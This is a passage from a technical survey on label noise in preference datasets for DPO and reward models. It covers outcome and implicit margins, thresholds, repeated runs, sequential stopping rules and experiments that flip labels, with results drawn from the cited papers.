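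In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) checked the labels in five public preference datasets by scoring every pair with an independent reward model. In four of the datasets, the model scored the chosen response higher in only 70% to 80% of pairs. The other 20% to 30% aren't necessarily reversed, because the reward model can be wrong too, and disagreement is most likely when two responses are nearly equal.

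In HelpSteer, one of the four, most score differences were close to zero. DPO on HelpSteer raised a Llama model's average over 14 benchmarks from 50.09 to only 50.44, while DPO on TuluDPO, the best of the five datasets, raised it to 53.96. HelpSteer is also smaller and has more poorly written prompts, so its narrow margins may not be the main reason for the small gain.

Djuhera and colleagues then combined the five datasets and kept only pairs whose label matched the reward model's preference. They also filtered by prompt quality and the chosen response's score. The resulting dataset was 30% smaller than TuluDPO and raised the Llama model's average to 56.04. This is evidence that filtering can help, but they didn't use a minimum margin, so it doesn't show how high a threshold should be.

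### Outcome margin and implicit margin

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, report that pairs with a small implicit margin make the best training data. This seems to contradict the results above, but the implicit margin is a different measure, which DPO computes from the model's own probabilities.

The outcome margin comes from running the candidates, whereas the implicit margin depends only on the two texts and the model. In the running-time example, replacing the short test with the longer one increases the outcome margin from about 20 ms to about 600 ms but doesn't change the implicit margin, because the programs are the same. If training then makes the model more likely to write the faster program, the implicit margin grows but the running times don't change.

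A small outcome margin means that the label may be due to chance, whereas a small implicit margin means that the model doesn't clearly favour either response and may still learn from the pair. DPO also gives a pair with a small implicit margin more weight in the gradient than one with a large positive implicit margin, which is useful if the label is right but harmful if it is wrong.

Qi and colleagues calculated implicit margins with one model and used the selected pairs to train another with DPO. They compared the 10% of pairs with the lowest margins with a random 10% and with the full dataset. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

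| Dataset | Lowest 10% | Random 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.92 | 16.58 | 17.84 |
| Skywork | 20.56 | 19.60 | 18.13 |
| UltraFeedback | 18.41 | 17.53 | 18.44 |
| RLHFlow | 19.85 | 18.57 | 18.74 |

The selected pairs beat the random ones on all four datasets, by 0.9 to 1.3 points. Any one of these differences could be due to chance, though all four are less likely to be. On Skywork, even the random 10% beat the full dataset, so part of the advantage over full training may come from using less data rather than from choosing it well. The differences are much smaller than the 12 points that Xiao and colleagues gained by widening the narrowest outcome margin.

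The definitions alone don't show whether the findings conflict. Qi and colleagues took the implicit margins from a model that had already been preference-trained, so the margins partly reflect the model's estimate of each response's quality. A small implicit margin could therefore indicate a real near-tie, the kind of pair that the other experiments suggest avoiding.

The way the datasets were built makes a conflict less likely, at least for UltraFeedback. Qi and colleagues report that each of its pairs consists of the highest- and lowest-scoring of several responses, so their method selected small implicit margins from pairs that mostly had large outcome margins. Xiao and colleagues got their worst results from pairs in which both responses scored well, and those would be rare in such a dataset.

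Pairs with the lowest implicit margins can still be a problem. Qi and colleagues rank margins by their signed value, so the lowest are negative, meaning the model scores the rejected response higher. Either the model is wrong and the pair is a valuable correction, or the label is wrong. In a separate test on SHP, reward models trained on the lowest 5% of pairs reached 62.8% accuracy, compared with 70.6% for the lowest 10% and 71.1% for the lowest 15%. Wrong labels concentrated at the very bottom could explain this, but so could the smaller size of the 5% set, and there was no random set of the same size for comparison.

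It therefore seems sensible to first use the outcome margin to remove pairs whose labels chance could easily have produced, and then to prefer small implicit margins among the remaining pairs. This is an inference from separate experiments, each of which sorted pairs by only one margin. A direct test would compare training on each of the four combinations of small and large margins, using the same number of pairs for each.

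### What a threshold costs

A threshold removes real differences as well as ties. At $2.77\sigma$, a pipeline discards 44% of comparisons with a true difference of $3\sigma$ and 89% of those with a true difference of $1\sigma$. It has already completed both runs in each comparison it discards. It would need about 9,200 comparisons with a true difference of $1\sigma$ to keep 1,000 pairs.

The pairs that pass the threshold are also easier. If half of the comparisons have a true difference of $1\sigma$ and half have one of $4\sigma$, the smaller differences make up only 12% of the pairs that pass. A coding model's training data would then contain many pairs of a working program and a broken one, but few of a good program and a slightly better one. As the model improves, it makes fewer obvious mistakes, and more of the useful comparisons fall below the threshold.

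Pairs that pass the threshold despite a small true difference have misleadingly large margins. If the true difference is $1\sigma$, every pair above the threshold has a measured margin at least 2.77 times as large. A developer who weights training pairs by margin would give these pairs too much weight.

Filtering can also change the mix of tasks a model is trained on. In the first version of the filtered dataset by Djuhera and colleagues, the share of information-seeking questions was about 20 percentage points lower than in TuluDPO, and the share of reasoning tasks was about 13 points lower. A Llama model trained on it was slightly worse at following instructions and writing code than one trained on TuluDPO. The researchers then added 17,000 mathematics and coding pairs and 3,000 information-seeking and reasoning pairs, partly by relaxing the filter, and the model trained on the larger dataset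 did better than the TuluDPO version at both. Their filter didn't use margins, but a margin threshold could have the same effect, because differences are easier to measure in some tasks than in others.

A developer can check for this by comparing the mix of tasks before and after applying the threshold. If an important type of task has nearly disappeared, the developer can lower the threshold for that type and accept more wrong labels, or do more runs for those comparisons. If the loss supports ties, the developer can also keep the near-ties and train on them as ties.

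## How many repeated runs a comparison needs

A margin threshold discards comparisons whose outcome could be due to noise. Repeated runs reduce the noise itself, so a pipeline can keep more comparisons and still produce fewer wrong labels. But they take a lot of compute, and they only help if they repeat the part of the process that is random.

### Rerunning the check or the whole branch

Rerunning the check on a saved final result takes little compute, but it averages out only the noise in the check. Rerunning the whole branch also averages out noise from the agent's later choices and the environment. If the candidates are finished programs, the agent has no later choices to make, so rerunning the check in a fresh sandbox is enough.

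Suppose a pipeline runs a branch $n$ times and checks each final result $m$ times. If all these repetitions are independent, the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{V_{\text{branch}}}{n} + \frac{V_{\text{check}}}{nm}$$

where $V_{\text{check}}$ is the variance that comes from the check and $V_{\text{branch}}$ the variance from everything before it. If one branch costs $c_{\text{branch}}$ and one check $c_{\text{check}}$, a fixed budget gives the smallest variance at

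$$m = \sqrt{\frac{c_{\text{branch}}}{c_{\text{check}}} \cdot \frac{V_{\text{check}}}{V_{\text{branch}}}}$$

Li and colleagues timed the parts of their method on batches of 64 runs. Restoring the forks took 36.2 seconds, continuing the alternative branches took 28.1 seconds, and testing the results took 6.3 seconds, so producing a branch took about ten times as long as checking it. In the invented outage example, the check contributed 8% of the variance. The formula gives $m$ = 0.9, so each branch should get one check, and any spare compute time should go to more branches. If the check contributed half of the variance, three checks per branch would be best.

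### Sample sizes for two pass rates

The number of runs depends mainly on how far apart the candidates are. To detect a difference between true pass rates $p_A$ and $p_B$, each branch needs about

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2\,\big[p_A(1-p_A) + p_B(1-p_B)\big]}{(p_A - p_B)^2}$$

runs. Here $\alpha$ is the chance of declaring a difference between two equal candidates, $\beta$ is the chance of missing a real difference, and the $z$ values are the matching points of the normal distribution. For a two-sided error of 5% and a power of 80% ($\beta$ = 20%), they are 1.96 and 0.84, and the square of their sum is 7.85. Telling 0.6 from 0.5 therefore takes 7.85 × 0.49 / 0.01, or 385 runs per branch.

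A training label doesn't need as much certainty as a published finding. If the pipeline simply picks the branch with the higher pass rate and should be right 90% of the time, 1.64 replaces 7.85 in the formula. The last column of the table counts half of the ties as correct:

| True pass rates | Runs per branch for 5% error and 80% power | Runs per branch to pick the better one 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
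| 0.90 and 0.10 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.98 and 0.80 | 44 | 10 |
| 0.99 and 0.89 | 85 | 18 |
| 0.60 and 0.50 | 385 | 81 |
| 0.95 and 0.90 | 432 | 91 |

The formula is an approximation and becomes unreliable for very small numbers of runs. If one branch passes all three of its runs and the other fails all three, the difference isn't significant at the 5% level in Fisher's exact test. Distinguishing pass rates of 0.9 and 0.1 with that test takes seven runs per branch.

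For numeric scores with standard deviation $s$ and a true difference of $\delta$, a comparison needs $2(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2 s^2/\delta^2$ runs per agent. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* applies this formula to whole benchmark scores. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting an improvement of 2 points takes about 9 runs of the benchmark, and detecting 1 point takes 36, because halving the difference quadruples the number of runs. Nine runs of a 500-task benchmark give each agent 4,500 attempts, whereas a preference pair can use only the attempts at its own fork.

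With this many runs, certainty about close comparisons is unaffordable. Bhardwaj's technical report on testing agents, *AgentAssay* (2026), puts the cost of a complex agent run with a frontier model at $5 to $15. At that price, 385 runs for each of two branches would cost $3,850 to $11,550 per pair. Branches from a late fork are shorter and cheaper, but still too expensive to run this many times.

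### Majority votes and unanimity

With only a few runs per candidate, a pipeline needs a rule for combining them. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, studied the same problem for people who label data and sometimes make mistakes. If each of $2N+1$ independent labels is correct with probability $p$, the majority is correct with probability

$$q = \sum_{i=0}^{N} \binom{2N+1}{i}\, p^{\,2N+1-i}\,(1-p)^i$$

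If a check fails a correct program in 5% of runs, the majority of three runs is wrong with probability 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or 0.7%. Five runs reduce this to 0.1%. Sheng and colleagues note that the gain depends on the starting quality, meaning the probability that a single label is correct. Using three labels instead of one raises quality from 0.70 to about 0.78, but at a starting quality of 0.90, more than three labels add little. Below 0.5, voting lowers quality, so a test that fails a correct program in most runs will fail it even more often by majority vote.

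Unanimity is stricter. A pair forms only if all runs of one candidate pass and all runs of the other fail. A correct program with a 5% false-failure rate fails three times in a row only once in 8,000 attempts. However, both rules assume that a result is simply right or wrong, which isn't true of intermittent faults. In the download example, fix A passes in 98% of runs and fix B in 80%:

| Rule | Chance that a pair forms | Share of pairs reversed |
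|---|---|---|
| One run each | 21% | 7.5% |
| Three runs each, more passes wins | 50% | 6.2% |
| Three runs each, majority vote | 10% | 1.0% |
| Three runs each, unanimity | 0.8% | under 0.1% |

Counting passes finds the difference more often, but it also counts a single stall against fix A. The majority vote forgives the stall and, in most cases, forgives fix B's real fault as well. Unanimity gives the cleanest labels and almost never produces a pair, because fix B would have to fail three times in a row. A developer who wants the model to learn about unreliable code therefore needs the pass counts and more than three runs, with a minimum margin between the counts. (The share of passes can also serve as a soft label, if the training loss accepts one.)

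### Stopping when the evidence is sufficient

Fixing the number of runs in advance wastes runs when the first few are enough to decide the comparison. A sequential test evaluates the evidence after every run and stops once it is strong enough. The best-known one is the sequential probability ratio test, which *Sequential Sampling for Binary Classification* (2026) traces to Abraham Wald's work of 1945. Wald showed that it is optimal for deciding between two hypotheses that each specify exact probabilities.

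Bhardwaj uses this sequential test to check whether an agent's pass rate has dropped below a threshold. A fixed sample needs about 100 runs to detect a drop of 10 points. Bhardwaj reports that the sequential test needed 78% fewer runs in experiments on three scenarios, but elsewhere in the same report gives the reduction as about half. The reduction depends on how far the true rate is from the threshold.

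A preference pair compares two unknown pass rates instead of one rate with a threshold. One can adapt the test by running both branches in rounds and counting only the decisive rounds, in which one branch passes and the other fails. Take as the two hypotheses that A wins 75% of the decisive rounds and that B wins 75% of them. Each win for A multiplies the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the results favour the first hypothesis over the second, by 0.75/0.25 = 3. Each win for B divides it by 3. For an error rate of 5%, the ratio has to reach 0.95/0.05 = 19 in one direction. A lead of two wins gives 9 and a lead of three gives 27, so the algorithm is:

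1. Run both branches once, in random order.
2. If exactly one of them passes, give it a win. If both pass or both fail, leave the count unchanged.
3. If one branch is three wins ahead, label it "chosen" and stop.
4. After a set maximum number of rounds, void the comparison. Otherwise, go back to step 1.

The 5% applies when the better branch really wins 75% of the decisive rounds. For other pass rates, the odds of a correct label are the cube of the ratio between the two candidates' odds of passing. Without a maximum, the test would behave as follows:

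| True pass rates | Average number of rounds | Share of pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and 0.10 | 4 | under 0.1% |
| 0.98 and 0.80 | 17 | under 0.1% |
| 0.99 and 0.89 | 30 | under 0.1% |
| 0.60 and 0.50 | 16 | 23% |
| 0.95 and 0.90 | 48 | 10% |
| 0.97 and 0.97 | 155 | no true preference |

At 0.60 against 0.50, a fixed sample would need about 27 runs per branch to match the accuracy this test reaches with an average of 16. The last row shows why step 4 is necessary. Two equally good programs rarely produce a decisive round, but one will always get three wins ahead by luck if the test runs long enough.

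Raising the maximum number of rounds produces more labels but also more spurious pairs. With at most 10 rounds, 29% of the comparisons between fix A and fix B end in a label, and 0.4% of the comparisons in the last row end in a spurious pair. With at most 20, these figures rise to 73% and 2.8%.

Another option is to stop repeating runs once the estimated pass rates are precise enough. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) distinguishes this from stopping at a decision boundary and describes precision as the more natural goal for many evaluations, because they aim to describe a model's performance. A preference label, however, only has to show which candidate is better. If one branch has passed every time and the other has failed every time, measuring both rates more precisely adds nothing to the label.

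### Rerunning only the loser

Repetition is most efficient when it targets the runs most likely to be wrong. In the earlier example with 1,000 candidate pairs, a 3% false-failure rate and no false passes, the pipeline formed 194 correct pairs and about 47 spurious ones.

Now the pipeline reruns the check once on the losing result of each pair and discards the pair if that result passes. The loser in a spurious pair is correct, so it fails again only 3% of the time, which leaves 1.4 of the 47 spurious pairs. All 194 correct pairs remain, because their losers are incorrect and always fail again. The spurious share falls from 19% to 0.7%. The reruns add 241 checks to the original 2,000, or 12%, whereas running every check three times would add 200%.

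The winners in this example don't need to be rerun because the check never passes an incorrect result. This changes on a harder task. Suppose that both results are correct in 200 comparisons, exactly one is correct in 200, and both are incorrect in 600, with false failures and false passes both at 3%. One run each gives a spurious share of 20%, and rerunning the loser lowers it only to 16%. Most of the spurious pairs consist of two incorrect results, one of which passed by accident. The loser of such a pair usually fails again when rerun, so the pair is kept. Rerunning both results and keeping the pair only if both scores repeat lowers the share to 0.8% but discards about 6% of the correct pairs.

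The rule also loses evidence of intermittent faults. In the download example, fix B passes its rerun 80% of the time, so 4% of comparisons produce a pair instead of 21%, although only 0.8% of those pairs are reversed.

For a decision in the middle of a run, the pipeline would have to rerun the losing branch rather than the check, and this helps little if the two decisions have similar success rates. With success rates of 0.6 and 0.5, rerunning the loser reduces the share of reversed pairs from 40% to 35% and discards more than half of the pairs. Rerunning works well against rare errors in the check, but here success and failure are both common.

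### When failures repeat

All of these figures assume that a second run fails independently of the first. In practice, whatever caused the first failure may still be there. The table returns to the example with 47 spurious pairs and varies the chance that a false failure happens again in the rerun:

| Chance that a false failure repeats | Spurious share after rerunning the loser |
|---|---|
| 3% (independent) | 0.7% |
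| 20% | 4.6% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 100% | 19% |

Reusing a sandbox makes a rerun more likely to repeat the first run's failure. If the first run filled the disk or left a process occupying a network port, the second run can fail for the same reason. Reuse can also let a broken program pass the rerun. For example, a program that never creates its database table may pass because an earlier test left the table behind, and the pipeline then voids a correct pair.

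A fresh sandbox removes these leftovers but doesn't fix faults in the machine or the build system. Jha and colleagues discard two warm-up runs rather than one, which suggests that set-up failures can happen back to back. They don't report how often a second run fails after the first one does. A pipeline can measure this by rerunning known correct solutions after each failure. If the failures cluster, it should wait a while and do the rerun on another machine.

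Voting has the same weakness. Suppose that one percentage point of the 5% false-failure rate comes from a problem that affects all three runs at once. The majority is then wrong 1.5% of the time instead of 0.7%, and no number of extra runs on that machine can bring the rate below 1%. For averages, $n$ runs with a correlation of $r$ between any two of them are worth

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,r}$$

independent runs. If $r$ is 0.2, ten runs are worth 3.6, and even a thousand are worth less than 5.

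A fault that affects every run of only one branch causes a systematic shift that repetition can't remove, so more runs help only after the developer has fixed the cause. In the earlier example of a shared request allowance, where the better decision always ran second, 61% of the pairs were reversed. Running each decision 100 times in the same order would raise that to about 93%.

### Shared seeds and shared conditions

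Correlation between runs of the same candidate is harmful, but correlation between the two candidates can be useful. The label depends on the difference between their scores, and the variance of that difference is

$$\mathrm{Var}(S_A - S_B) = \mathrm{Var}(S_A) + \mathrm{Var}(S_B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(S_A, S_B)$$

The covariance is positive if the same conditions tend to raise or lower both scores. Using the same fault schedule, test order and random seeds (numbers that fix the output of a random number generator) for both branches can make this more likely.

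Comparing programs under the same conditions helps most when those conditions cause most of the noise. Suppose the load on a test machine varies running times with a standard deviation of 50 ms, and all other causes contribute a standard deviation of 10 ms. If the pipeline times two programs under unrelated loads, the difference between their times has a standard deviation of 72 ms. If both programs run under the same load, its effect cancels out and the standard deviation falls to 14 ms, which reduces the required number of runs by a factor of 26.

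Exposing both decisions to the same outages helps little when the agent's later choices cause most of the noise. Suppose an outage affects one run in ten. Decision A succeeds in 70% of continuations without an outage and decision B in 60%, while both succeed in 10% with one. Using the same outages for both then reduces the variance of the difference in success rates by only 11%.

Using the same seed for the model's sampling in both branches helps little. The branches begin with different actions, so the model soon chooses between different tokens with different probabilities, and the same random numbers no longer lead to similar choices. Even runs that should be identical soon diverge. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* found that half of the pairs of DeepSWE-preview runs at temperature 0 had diverged by token 56. In one case with Qwen3-32B, two runs shared their first 93 tokens, then one continued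 with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

Li and colleagues found that the outcomes of original and alternative branches had a positive covariance, which rose from 0.044 early in training to 0.128 at the end. They calculated it within groups of comparisons with the same task, a similar position in the run and similar opening actions. The agent sampled each continuation independently, so the covariance isn't evidence for shared seeds. It more likely arose because some forks in a group were easier than others for both branches. Such differences raise the covariance across forks but don't reduce the noise in a comparison at any one fork.

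Sharing conditions can also increase the variance of the difference. If two branches compete for the same request allowance, one succeeds at the expense of the other, so their covariance is negative. If every round uses the same conditions, the label only shows which candidate is better under those conditions. For example, fix B would pass every time on an idle machine. The conditions should therefore be the same for both branches within a round but change between rounds.

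### More pairs or more runs per pair

A developer with a fixed budget can spend it on more reliable labels or on more pairs. Sheng and colleagues compare buying a new example, which costs $C_U$ to acquire and $C_L$ to label, with buying another label for an existing example, which costs only $C_L$. They tested labelling strategies on 12 classification datasets, flipping labels at random to simulate mistakes and training decision trees on the results. Repeated labels often helped, but not always. When unlabelled examples cost money, even labelling every example several times could be considerably better than labelling each one once. Choosing which examples to relabel generally worked better than relabelling all of them.

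Among $N$ labels with flip rate $\varepsilon$, the correct ones outnumber the wrong ones by $N(1-2\varepsilon)$ on average. The chance variation in this surplus grows with $\sqrt{N}$, so $N(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ is a rough measure of the labels' combined value. At a flip rate of 30%, taking the majority of three labels doubles the value of each pair, which is worthwhile if producing the two candidates costs at least about as much as labelling them once. At a flip rate of 5%, the majority adds only 20%, so producing the candidates would have to cost at least about nine times as much as one label for the repeats to be worthwhile.

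Li and colleagues timed a batch of ordinary runs at 78.0 seconds and its tests at 9.4 seconds, a ratio of about 8. At that ratio, checking every finished result three times would clearly be worthwhile at a flip rate of 30% but not quite at 5%. Rerunning only the losers would still make sense at 5% because it takes much less time.

When candidates take almost no effort to produce but labels take a lot, there is more reason to label new pairs than to repeat labels on old ones. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) reports that labelling many examples once is better than labelling a few repeatedly, provided that the labels are good enough to begin with. Relabelling may still help if it is targeted. *ActiveLab* (2023) chooses which examples to relabel, so it avoids repeating labels that are probably right. In an experiment with 1,500 unlabelled examples still available, it matched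 or beat a method that labelled only new examples, and its advantage was larger when the labels were noisier. *Clean or Annotate* (2021) also relabels the examples that are most likely to be wrong, and *Deep Active Re-Labeling* (2026) reports that targeted rechecking removes more errors than random rechecking. All four papers study ordinary classification labels, so they support the general principle but not any particular number of runs for preference pairs.

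For decisions in the middle of a run, another label requires another branch, which costs about as much as a branch from a new fork. Li and colleagues compared ways of distributing the branches while giving each version the same 48 hours of GPU time. The signal-to-noise ratio measures how clearly the training signal stands out from its variation, relative to training without forks:

| Forks per run | Alternatives per fork | Tasks solved | Relative signal-to-noise ratio |
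|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 36.2% | 2.1 |
| 2 | 2 | 35.8% | 2.35 |
| 1 | 4 | 35.0% | 2.8 |
| 4 | 2 | 36.6% | 2.55 |

The first three versions use four branches per run. Concentrating those branches on fewer decisions made the signal cleaner but the trained agent slightly worse, so covering more decisions seems to have mattered more than measuring each one precisely. However, each result comes from a single training run. The 0.4-point difference between the first two versions could easily be chance, and the 1.2-point difference between the first and third is only moderately convincing. The last version uses twice as many branches per run, and its 0.4-point lead over the first could just as easily be chance.

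Li and colleagues averaged the outcomes of the alternatives but compared that average with a single outcome of the original run, so the noise in the original outcome remained. If the original and alternative outcomes vary equally, using four alternatives reduces the variance of the difference by only 37.5% compared with using one, and adding more can't reduce it by more than half. Running each branch twice would reduce it by 50% with two extra runs instead of three.

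The case for single runs may be weaker for DPO than for reinforcement learning, because errors at individual forks have less chance to average out in a fixed set of pairs. A DPO pipeline also discards forks where all branches have the same outcome, so it can run each branch once at many forks and then rerun branches only at the forks that produced a pair.

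## What flipped labels do to DPO and reward models

Repeated runs and margin thresholds remove many wrong labels, but some always remain. To measure their effect, researchers swap "chosen" and "rejected" in a random share of the pairs in an existing preference dataset, then compare a model trained on the result with one trained on the original labels. Most of these experiments use conversations and summaries instead of agent runs, but they let researchers set the number of added errors exactly.

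### Why random flips weaken a preference without reversing it

With unlimited data, random flips would make a reward model less confident without changing which of two responses it prefers. Suppose that the better response wins with probability $p = \sigma(\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in reward and $\sigma$ is again the logistic function. If each label then flips with probability $\varepsilon$, regardless of what the pair contains, the recorded label favours the better response with probability

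$$\tilde{p} = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-2\varepsilon)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

The flips multiply the distance between $p$ and one half by $1-2\varepsilon$. As long as $\varepsilon$ is below 50%, this factor is positive, so $\tilde{p}$ stays on the same side of one half as $p$. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen et al., 2024) proves that a model that minimises the DPO loss over the whole distribution of noisy labels assigns exactly the probabilities $\tilde{p}$. A reward model minimises the same kind of loss, so the result also applies to it.

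The following table shows the shrinkage for three pairs, with the reward difference that a model would learn in brackets:

| No flips | 10% flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (4.6) | 0.89 (2.1) | 0.79 (1.3) | 0.60 (0.4) |
| 0.90 (2.2) | 0.82 (1.5) | 0.74 (1.0) | 0.58 (0.3) |
| 0.60 (0.4) | 0.58 (0.3) | 0.56 (0.2) | 0.52 (0.1) |

Every probability stays above 0.5, so a test that only checks which response gets the higher reward would show no damage, even though the model has become much less confident.

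Whether the loss of confidence matters depends on how developers use the reward model. If they use it to pick the best of several answers, only the ranking matters. If they use it for reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from a reference model, the size of the rewards matters too. If 20% of the labels are flipped, a reward difference of 2.2 shrinks to about 1.0, which has roughly the same effect on that pair as doubling the penalty.

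The shrinkage is also uneven, so a reward model that gives each response a single score can't fit all the labels exactly. If response A beats B with probability 0.9 and B beats C with probability 0.9, then without flips A's score is 2.2 above B's and 4.4 above C's. With 20% flips, the labels imply gaps of about 1.05 between A and B and between B and C, which add up to 2.1, but a gap of only 1.3 between A and C. The scores still rank the responses correctly if the dataset compares every pair equally often, but they may not if some pairs are compared more often than others.

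Replacing a label at random is milder than flipping it, because a random label is right half the time. If an experimenter replaces a share $r$ of the labels with coin tosses, the flip rate is $r/2$ and the shrinkage factor is $1-r$. Replacing half of the labels leaves 25% of all labels wrong, whereas flipping half of them removes all information about which response is better. Spurious pairs also have random labels, so a dataset in which 19% of pairs are spurious, as in the earlier example with 1,000 candidate pairs, is roughly comparable to one with 9.5% of its labels flipped.

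### DPO experiments from 2024

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on Anthropic HH, a collection of about 170,000 conversations with labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. They flipped up to 40% of the training labels and measured preference accuracy and win rate. Preference accuracy is the share of test pairs for which the model's implicit reward is higher for the chosen response. Win rate is how often GPT-4 prefers the model's response to the dataset's chosen response.

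| Labels flipped | Preference accuracy | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.63% | 54.36% |
| 10% | 62.27% | |
| 20% | 61.28% | |
| 30% | 58.54% | |
| 40% | 55.23% | 49.00% |

Raising the share of flipped labels from 0% to 20% reduced accuracy by 2.4 points, and raising it from 20% to 40% reduced accuracy by another 6.1. Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so with 40% of labels flipped, the model had lost over 60% of its advantage over guessing.

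Preference accuracy tests the DPO model as if it were a reward model, so these figures also give some indirect evidence of how flips affect reward models. A separate reward model may generalise differently, however, because it outputs its score directly, while DPO's implicit reward comes from the probabilities of whole responses.

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* found a smaller effect. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) describes DPO training of PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model, on about 60,000 pairs of step-by-step plans for everyday tasks. A larger model, PaLM 2-L, labelled the training pairs and also judged the trained model's plans against its own:

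| Labels flipped | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Before preference training | 47.74% |
| 0% | 83.16% |
| 10% | 83.04% |
| 20% | 81.53% |
| 30% | 79.56% |

Even with 30% of the labels flipped, the model kept 90% of the improvement from preference training. Each figure comes from a single training run and 861 test tasks, with a sampling error of about 1.3 points. The 3.6-point drop at 30% flips is therefore more convincing than the difference between 0% and 10%, which could be sampling error.

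Liang and colleagues tested DPO on two larger models and three datasets. UltraFeedback and Alpaca Comparison contain answers to instructions, and TL;DR contains summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared the models' answers with those of an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, and their summaries with the preferred summaries in the dataset. The table gives the win rates:

| Model and dataset | 0% flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
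|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 90.60% | 86.21% | 82.67% |
| Mistral-7B, Alpaca Comparison | 69.81% | 68.32% | 65.84% |
| Mistral-7B, TL;DR | 63.00% | 56.80% | 49.60% |
| Llama-2-7B, UltraFeedback | 60.50% | 56.15% | 54.04% |
| Llama-2-7B, Alpaca Comparison | 51.06% | 46.09% | 44.72% |
| Llama-2-7B, TL;DR | 56.80% | 42.40% | 35.20% |

Flipping 20% of the labels reduced the win rate by 1.5 to 14.4 points, and flipping 40% reduced it by 4.0 to 21.6. Both models lost the most on summaries. The comparison for Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback is less reliable than the rest, because Liang and colleagues took the 90.60% win rate without flips from an existing model, Zephyr-7B-β, instead of training their own. Some of the drop to 86.21% may therefore have other causes.

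### Does 10 points more noise cost 30 points of win rate?

Papers on noisy preferences often repeat a much larger figure for the damage. Liang and colleagues, for example, write that a 10% increase in the noise rate may reduce DPO's win rate by 30%, but the steepest decline in their own table is 14.4 points for a 20-point increase in flipped labels, or about 7 points for every 10.

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) reports that at noise rates below 30%, 10 points more noise reduced the win rate by less than 10 points. Another 10 points could reduce it by 20 to 30 points only when the noise rate was already above 40%, where labels are close to random. People who repeat the popular version of this result cite the paper, but they use the upper end of that range and leave out the 40% condition.

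Gao and colleagues also found that preference training remained useful with very noisy labels. In both tasks, the win rate was still above 50% when 45% of the labels were wrong. It fell below 50% when half of them were wrong, so training on random preferences did harm. So a developer with a flip rate of 10% has no reason to expect another 10 points of noise to cause a 30-point loss.

A simple calculation shows why the decline can be slow at first and then steep. Suppose that a model learns whether to prefer waiting for a signal to pausing for half a second by following the majority of the labels in pairs that contrast the two. The table shows how often the majority is right:

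| Labels flipped | 1 pair | 11 pairs | 101 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 20% | 80% | 98.8% | over 99.9% |
| 30% | 70% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 40% | 60% | 75% | 98% |
| 45% | 55% | 63% | 84% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

With 101 pairs, the model would almost always learn the right preference at a flip rate of 30%, and most of the drop in accuracy comes between 40% and 50%. If there is only one pair, accuracy falls by one percentage point for each point of noise. DPO similarly depends on correct labels outnumbering wrong ones for patterns that many pairs share, though it doesn't literally count votes.

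### When performance holds up

Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, made this idea more precise for DPO and related losses. Their simplified setting has two groups of inputs, and the correct response for one group is the wrong response for the other. If the language model represents each group's inputs as a tight cluster of vectors, and the two clusters lie far apart, a few wrong labels hardly change the boundary that the model learns between them.

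Their theorem concerns the population risk, which is the share of new pairs that the trained model ranks wrongly. Let $N$ be the number of training pairs, $d$ the number of dimensions of the vectors, and $\gamma$ a measure of how tightly each group clusters. If the groups are far enough apart and the flip rate satisfies

$$\tfrac{1}{2} - \varepsilon \;\ge\; C\left(1 + \tfrac{2}{\gamma}\right)\sqrt{(\ln N)/N}$$

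then, with high probability, the population risk is at most

$$c\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{d\gamma^2}{5(2+\gamma)}\right)$$

where $c$ and $C$ are constants. Because $C$ is unspecified, the theorem doesn't give a safe flip rate for a particular dataset. It does show how that rate changes with the amount of data. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 pairs, for example, makes the required distance from 50% about eight times smaller.

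The theorem applies only while the training loss remains within a constant factor of its starting value. This reasonably describes a short fine-tuning run, but the theorem does not cover training that continues until the model has fitted every label. Im and Li also assume that the flips are independent of one another and that each response is a single token. A coding agent's responses are much longer, and the errors in its labels may depend on what it wrote.

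Im and Li tested the theory by training a simple linear model on 512-dimensional artificial data. They varied how tightly the data clustered and the number of examples, and averaged each result over 100 runs. Accuracy held up at higher flip rates when the clusters were tighter or the dataset was larger.

They then trained all the parameters of Llama-3.1-8B with DPO on statements related to particular behaviours. They trained for two epochs (passes through the data), flipped between 0% and 50% of the labels in steps of 5 points, and averaged the results over ten runs. For "willingness to make acausal trades", the model's average vectors for the two groups of statements were 18.3 units apart, and accuracy held up over a wide range of flip rates. For "desire to remove safety precautions", they were only 5.1 units apart, and accuracy began to fall steadily at a lower flip rate.

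The distance also depends on the model. For the second behaviour, it was 3.3 in the smaller Llama-3.2-3B and 7.2 in the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B. Flips harmed the smaller model most and the instruction-tuned one least, although beyond a certain distance there was little further improvement. With only three models, other differences between them could also explain the order.

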